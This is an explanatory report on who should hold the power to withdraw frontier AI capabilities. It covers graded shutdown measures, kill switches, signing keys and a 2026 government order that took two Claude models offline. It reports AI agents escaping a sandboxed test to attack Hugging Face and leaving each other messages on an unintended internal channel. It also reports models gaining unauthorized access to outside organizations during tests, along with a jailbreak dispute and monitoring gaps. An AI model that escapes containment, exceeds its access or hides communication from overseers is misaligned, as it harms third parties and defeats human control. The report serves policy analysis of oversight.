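# Who Should Hold the Authority to Revoke a Frontier AI Capability

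## What it means to revoke an AI capability

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train such models and sell access to them. People use them to write software, look for security holes, do research and, increasingly, act on their behalf inside other computer systems. The companies test each model before release, but some dangers appear only once many people are using it. Others appear later, when users find ways to make the model do things its developer didn't know it could do. Someone may then have to take back a capability that people already rely on.

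Revocation is the withdrawal of an AI capability already in use. It can be as narrow as blocking one function or as wide as taking a whole model offline. The holder of this power is the person or body with the authority to decide on a revocation, even if someone else carries it out. The law provides little guidance on who that should be. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. No American AI law lets anyone order a running system to halt. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to pressure Anthropic into taking two of its Claude models offline. Proposals for a more settled arrangement give the power to the developer, a government agency, a government that keeps its own shutdown key, a court, or several key-holders who must act together, while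 some critics would give it to nobody.

### From usage caps to deleted weights

The idea of revocation as a graded set of measures comes from *Deployment corrections*, a think-tank paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023). They borrowed from cybersecurity, where response teams prepare for incidents, watch for them, act and then recover, and they took much of their list of measures from an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The list has five categories: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often people can use a model, limits on its features, limits on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Ordering these by severity and adding a separate step for returning to an older model, which the paper treats mainly as a fallback for customers, gives six steps.

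1. Limiting use. The capability stays, but fewer people get it, or each gets less of it. In January 2026 xAI confined image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Researchers had found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualized images an hour.
2. Blocking accounts. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more than that, and studied the ones it knew most about.
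3. Disabling one function. Five days after the subscriber limit, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company blocked the generation of such pictures only in places where they are illegal, DW reported, so a function can disappear in one country and survive in the next.
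4. Reverting to an older model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and users found it flattering them and agreeing with plain errors. The company went back to the earlier version within days, a case that *M-CARE* (2026) sets out in a collection of reports on AI misbehavior.
5. Stopping the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up.
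6. Deleting the weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run it. The nearest precedent is a small one: in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete models it had built from its users' pictures.

A developer can undo any of the first five. Deletion is final if no copies survive, and it also destroys evidence. One company's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions deletion as a last resort. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, would instead require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. The bill also adopts the 2023 vocabulary, asking the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework"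 that ranges from slowing a model down to shutting it off, with a backup or an earlier version for operations that depend on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly defines an off-switch as a set of documented procedures for limiting the rate of use, suspending a customer, retiring a version and, in a catastrophe, ending the whole service.

A developer can skip steps and apply different restrictions to different users. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, the company decides against exempting approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because they had been available so briefly that hardly anything depended on them. A model built into thousands of other products is harder to withdraw,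 and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to stop a model as more of their customers rely on it.

### Five roles behind one switch

A strong AI system runs across many machines and has no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests one button pressed by one person. Perez objects to the phrase because it makes a question about authority look like a question about engineering.

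Revoking an AI capability involves at least five roles. Someone has to detect the danger. The holder of the authority then decides whether the danger justifies revocation. Someone has to carry out that decision, which takes technical access the holder may lack. Others may be able to block it, either lawfully, as when a judge grants a stay (a suspension of an order while someone challenges it), or by refusing to cooperate. Finally, someone has to be able to restore the capability afterward.

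In everyday misuse, one company fills nearly all of these roles. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that detects suspicious activity on Claude, investigates it, identifies who is responsible where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. A bigger case could divide the roles among several institutions. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that runs in a cloud company's data centers, and university researchers discover that the model will write working attacks on hospital infusion pumps. They tell the national cybersecurity agency, which uses its legal authority to order that function withdrawn. The developer cannot isolate the function quickly, so the cloud company complies by cutting off the servers. A hospital chain that uses the same model to schedule its nurses goes to court, where a judge can stay the order. Under the statute, the model may return only when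 an independent laboratory certifies the repair. In this example, the university detects, the agency decides, the cloud company executes, the court can block, and the laboratory can restore, while the developer, which most people would expect to be in control, has none of the five roles.

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later.

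Perez also counts which piece tends to be missing. Two language models from rival laboratories sorted 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. Perez judged that in 632 incidents a stop was possible in principle but something necessary was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. This split depends a good deal on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, though many could be called technical. The split reverses for agents, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Naming who holds the authority to revoke would therefore help with many of the recorded harms, but it would not by itself provide the means to stop an agent.

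### What a revocation can reach

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never possess the model, so whoever controls the servers can cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, warns countries buying such access that an administrative order can end it at any time and without notice.

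Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can stop distributing it but cannot recall existing copies, which is why O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework. The same problem arises if someone steals a hosted model's weights. Some control remains, because large-scale use needs large data centers, and a cloud company can shut down a copy on its own machines if it can tell what is running there.

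Stopping even a hosted model does not stop or undo everything it started. An agent consists of a model that proposes actions and ordinary software that carries them out, often on a different firm's servers. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model's output, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs its software, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath, and the power supply. If the developer stops the model's output, the software may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the user's company cuts off one tool, the software may try another. Intervening at any of these places does not reverse messages already sent or payments already made.

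### Defaults and keys

A default-on system, such as today's hosted models, runs until a valid revocation order arrives. A default-off system stops unless somebody regularly renews its permission to run. The best-known proposal of this kind came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in 2024. It would require AI chips to have an "operating license", and a security module on each chip would check for a periodically renewed license key. Many chemical plants already use a similar design, in which a loss of power or signal drives the process to a safe state.

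A default-on design keeps a model on unless someone revokes it, so a cut cable or a hesitant official leaves a dangerous model running. The same failure stops a harmless model in a default-off design, which shuts a model down unless someone renews its authorization. Default-off also lets an official revoke a model by declining to renew it, without issuing an order that anyone could read or contest.

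Either design needs a way to tell a genuine order or license from a forged one. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative control because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. The usual remedy is a cryptographic key, which is a long secret number. Whoever has the key can compute a signature for a particular message, such as "stop this model" or "this model may run until Friday". A machine with the matching public number can check the signature without knowing the secret, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message.

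Anyone who copies a secret signing key can issue orders too, so organizations keep important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it only under set rules. The HSM signs messages without releasing the key. The rules can require approval from several people, and the key itself can also be split among them. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key approved the message, but not that the order was lawful or sensible. One critic of the Kill Switch Act, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that a shutdown button at every major AI company would itself become a target for thieves, forgers and extortionists.

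### Wrongful and missed revocation

Revocation can go wrong by withdrawing a capability that should have stayed (a wrongful revocation) or by leaving in place one that should have gone (a missed revocation). Perez illustrates both errors with the emergency button on an escalator. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Near Boston, in February 2026, people walked past a man trapped on an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority there then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Such publicity makes people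 more willing to press the button, including some who will press it for no good reason.

With AI, the trade-off arises because evidence of danger comes in degrees, and some harmless cases look like dangerous ones. A request to find a flaw in software may come from its owner or from a thief. Whoever holds the authority to revoke must decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. Lowering that threshold leads to more wrongful revocations but fewer missed ones.

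Elementary decision theory gives a rule for how probable a danger must be to justify revocation. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from a missed revocation and *W* the loss from a wrongful one. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *M*, and the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *W*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed revocation would do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one, the holder of the authority should act when the probability is above 1 percent. If it would do only four times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. This assumes that the revocation works and that the holder counts everybody's losses. The second assumption is probably weaker. A developer loses customers from a wrongful revocation, while strangers may bear most of the harm from a missed one, so the developer has a bias toward waiting. An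 official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a business's losses, has a bias toward revoking.

The ladder eases the problem somewhat, because *W* is small for a usage cap and large for a full stop. A suspicion too weak to justify the stop may still justify the cap. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown. They also warn that staff who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones.

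Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it is hard to get. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, in work connected with Claude Opus 4.6. Half of the attacks went undetected every time, Axios reported, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that triggers an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company has in effect accepted more wrongful pauses in order to miss fewer real attacks.

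### Speed, capture and legitimacy

Three tests help compare possible holders. The first is speed, the time from the first sign of danger until the capability is out of reach. A holder who can decide in a minute is still slow if the evidence takes a week to arrive or the people with server access take a day to act.

Capture occurs when an interested party steers the revocation power for its own benefit, either by getting it used or by preventing its use. For example, a company might get a rival's model suspended on a pretext, or a developer might talk an agency out of a suspension the agency ought to order.

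A revocation is legitimate if the people it affects, including those who lose by it, have good reason to accept it. That depends on whether the holder of the power follows rules known in advance, gives reasons, answers to somebody, and allows challenges. It also depends on who may lift the revocation and what evidence they need. Holding a hearing before the order would make the revocation more legitimate but slower. Requiring several people to agree makes the power harder to misuse, but it also gives a developer who wants to keep a dangerous model running more people to try to win over.

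## How the US government took two Claude models offline in June 2026

The clearest case of a government revoking a frontier model began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it, with fewer restrictions, only to vetted organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them.

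Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the answer when a request seems to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The government had helped test the safeguards and knew the release was coming. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release, while a source close to the company told Axios only that they had notice and did not object.

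### From a phone call to a shutdown

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

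Accounts of the next few hours differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the new model. According to a Politico report relayed by Digital Today, officials asked for a voluntary takedown within 24 hours and Anthropic refused. All three accounts would fit a request followed by an ultimatum, but they come mostly from unnamed people on one side or the other.

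The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

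Formally, Americans could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., while the company's other models remained available.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which also reported that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction.

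### Two accounts of the danger

The administration made its public case mainly through David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and had been the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House had the National Security Agency (NSA) check Amazon's findings before acting, and that the agency concluded users could remove the safeguards.

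Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described something much smaller. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. The government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

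Sources also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled the company's opening position as "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both may be honest recollections, since a company that considers a finding trivial will argue about it before fixing it, and officials who consider it serious will hear that as a refusal.

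Anthropic later tried to settle the technical question by giving the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

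These results matter because failing to revoke a model does only as much harm as revoking it would have prevented. If an attacker who loses Fable can get the same help from Haiku, revoking Fable prevents little harm. The tests are therefore good evidence that the behavior in Amazon's report did not by itself justify a worldwide shutdown, although they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. Outside security experts made the same point in an open letter to the administration.

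They are weaker evidence on what officials seem to have feared, that someone could use the bypass to reach the underlying model's much stronger abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That argument concerns the underlying model and would hold even if Amazon's finding were trivial. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

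The jailbreak also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to get around Fable's safeguards. An earlier dispute may explain it better. A couple of weeks before, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, and a source close to Anthropic said no threat was needed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had also added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that officials had approved, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

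Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to saying so before a House committee in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He added that such assessments are the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

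### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more.

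The dispute began with a full shutdown and ended with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable then passes the blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. That figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

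Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase of the researchers' view. It is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI found the first changes inadequate, though safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one particular technique.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable came back worldwide.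 Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its other partners in the US and abroad.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts the outage as 18 days, ending when the controls were lifted on June 30. For Fable's users it lasted 19 days, because they did not regain access until July 1.

In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The company also promised to let government testers examine its most capable new models, and their safeguards, before broad release.

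In June there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The draft would give officials and developers common terms for discussing how serious a jailbreak is, although they could still disagree about the scores.

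### Is using a hosted model an export?

An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release. The administration turned to export law to compel Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

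New controls normally go through a public process. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular item, and the requirement applies at once. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They usually concern dealings with specific parties, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

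The letter rested on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other permits a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick invoked the second provision to cover every foreign person in the world, including Canadians.

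The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to France. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and the company would have had to know each user's nationality.

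All of this assumes that letting someone use a hosted model releases or exports something. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only employees, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The model's outputs might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include help building cyberattack tools.

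Export controls are hardest to apply to access to the running model, because they have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous outputs. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts as the technical one. Even so, he found the legal framework plausible on its face.

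Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, is more skeptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code.

Commerce would probably reply, according to the essay, that users can extract a good deal from a model's answers alone. In distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. But the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release. This is probably the weakest step in the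 essay, which also notes Anthropic's warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have already extracted abilities from American models in this way.

The essay also argues against Rozenshtein's theory about outputs. Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs, and an output that nobody has requested yet is again only potential access.

The government's past conduct makes its position harder to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though they sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already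 has. A customer's lawsuit might have resolved the question, but the customer dropped it after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Who did what

Amazon detected the supposed danger, and the government says it checked for itself. Lutnick made the decision at Trump's direction, without a formal review by other departments. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not require one. Anthropic carried out the order, since the government could not shut the models down itself and relied on the threat of penalties. A court could have blocked the order, but Anthropic chose to comply while stating its objections.

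More people were involved in restoring the models than in taking them offline. CAISI and the NSA examined the repairs, the heads of several agencies gave their approval one by one, Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Anthropic switched the models back on. None of this followed a published procedure. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria would govern the models' return and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

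It is also less clear than it looks who decided to take the models offline and who only carried out the decision. Lutnick's written order cut off only foreigners, and Anthropic cut off Americans. A developer able to verify its users' nationality could have fully complied with the same letter and kept its American customers, even though Lutnick wanted the models offline.

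## The case for leaving the power with the developer

The June dispute ended with a new classifier that only Anthropic could build. If the decision had been Anthropic's alone, Fable would have stayed online while the company built it. But Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was trivial, so it might never have built the classifier at all. The case for leaving revocation with developers is strong on their knowledge and abilities, but weaker on whether they will want to use them.

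### The argument, premise by premise

1. The developer sees the evidence first. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers where the developer can log it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document from May 2026 on how the company meets its legal duties, lists automated monitoring, warnings from employees and complaints from users among the ways it learns of an incident.
2. The developer knows what each measure will break. It has the customer list and can call the customers who would suffer most. Before Fable's release, for example, the makers of the Firefox browser used an early version of Mythos to find 271 bugs, which they fixed in a single release. Anthropic knew that they depended on it, while an official might not have.
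3. The developer can pick the mildest measure that works. In plans from 2024 for handling new jailbreaks, Anthropic (2026) described retraining its classifiers on the new technique. If that took too long, it would change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its limits. An outside body without access to the classifiers can only ask for such a repair or order something blunter.
4. The developer already controls the servers, or has a contract with the cloud company that does. It need not send an order to anyone who might doubt it, misread it or refuse it.
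5. The developer will use the power when it should.

Every premise except the last concerns the developer's ability, and those premises are mostly right for hosted models. They also reinforce one another, since a developer that can take mild measures can reasonably act on weaker evidence than an official who can only order a full shutdown.

A developer may be the best-placed observer of its model and still need others to tell it what harm its model has caused, because logs record what people ask the model, and much of the harm happens later and elsewhere. In one of the hypothetical cases that O'Brien and colleagues use to explain how a developer should respond, the company learns from investigative journalists' reporting that people are using its model to destabilize a small country's government. OpenAI also includes journalists and regulators in its list of detection channels.

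### Who decides inside the companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The two officers approve the report and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of the shareholders.

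The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a model. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

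At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026, also provides for a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, which should be as targeted as possible. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. This is formally a broader check than Anthropic's policy provides in ordinary cases. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group's chair works with the leadership on an immediate response.

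Neither company's rules let an outsider force a halt. OpenAI acknowledges legal duties to report certain incidents, but reporting an incident doesn't give a regulator control. The companies can also rewrite their rules, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

The February version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed what many readers had taken for a promise to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old text already contained an escape clause in case competitors failed to match Anthropic's standards. They found the change less alarming than it first looked,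 partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but in most circumstances it has no duty to. The main exception is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. It has committed in that case to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

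### What companies have withdrawn or paused on their own

Developers do apply the milder measures to models already in use. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in 2025, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026. Both companies acted after the problems had become public, and both kept the product on sale in some form.

The larger voluntary steps of 2026 concerned models that the public could not yet use. Constantin (2026) reported on August 7, in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, that OpenAI was pausing work on its coming model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Under the company's framework, a model is critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

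OpenAI went further on August 18. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and had put on hold its largest planned training run and a significant share of its work on Astra and on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a good time to slow down". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

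In this episode, OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof and gave up time on its most valuable project, as a responsible holder of the power would. But it also decided when the threshold applied, what counted as an adequate safeguard and when work could resume, and nobody outside the company could have made it wait longer. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, which is less suspicious given that the 2025 text had said OpenAI expected to revise the rules before any model reached the critical level.

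Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar delay on November 30 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes legislation. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

These pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a cost for safety without being ordered to, but they are weaker evidence about revocation. Delaying an unreleased model postpones revenue, while withdrawing a released one takes away something customers have paid for and built into their own products. No company in these cases took its best-selling model offline because of what the model could do.

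### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of the claim that a developer sees trouble first. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the tasks they had been set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified, and attributes most of it to a research model that the company had never released.

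There were warnings before the agents escaped. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the timeline that OpenAI presented at a security conference in August. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal system not intended for that purpose. In early July, their activity caused an outage on that system. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw it had found, but agents later escaped through a different one.

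Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. Booth (2026) reported in Time, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. By then, OpenAI had noticed unexpected behavior and was investigating. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned they were already invalid because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

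OpenAI owned the models, the servers and the logs, but the victim still recognized the attack first, mainly because OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Having the logs is an advantage only if someone reads them, and a developer who misjudges a model is likely to misjudge how closely to watch it. Anthropic acknowledged its own mistake the same month, saying that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

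OpenAI replies that the test was unlike its public service. In its technical report on the incident, it argues that the safeguards it uses on released models would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. That is plausible, since OpenAI had deliberately turned some safeguards off, but the company made this judgment after the fact, having missed the behavior the first time. OpenAI also cooperated with a separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to that investigation.

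The company then paid for new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20 percent extra computing power. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central stop system for the company's research computers. Monitoring software sends the system the identity of a job that should stop. The next time that job asks a model for output, the computer checks its permission and refuses if it has been withdrawn. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the computers briefly store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The design is default-off, so the computers refuse all the requests Control Room covers if it fails or if someone switches it off or tampers with it.

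Control Room makes a stop faster once a person or system has decided on it, but it helps less with the earlier steps, where OpenAI lost days in July. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert at the company that did not lead to the expected stop, which is one reason to connect the monitoring directly to the switch.

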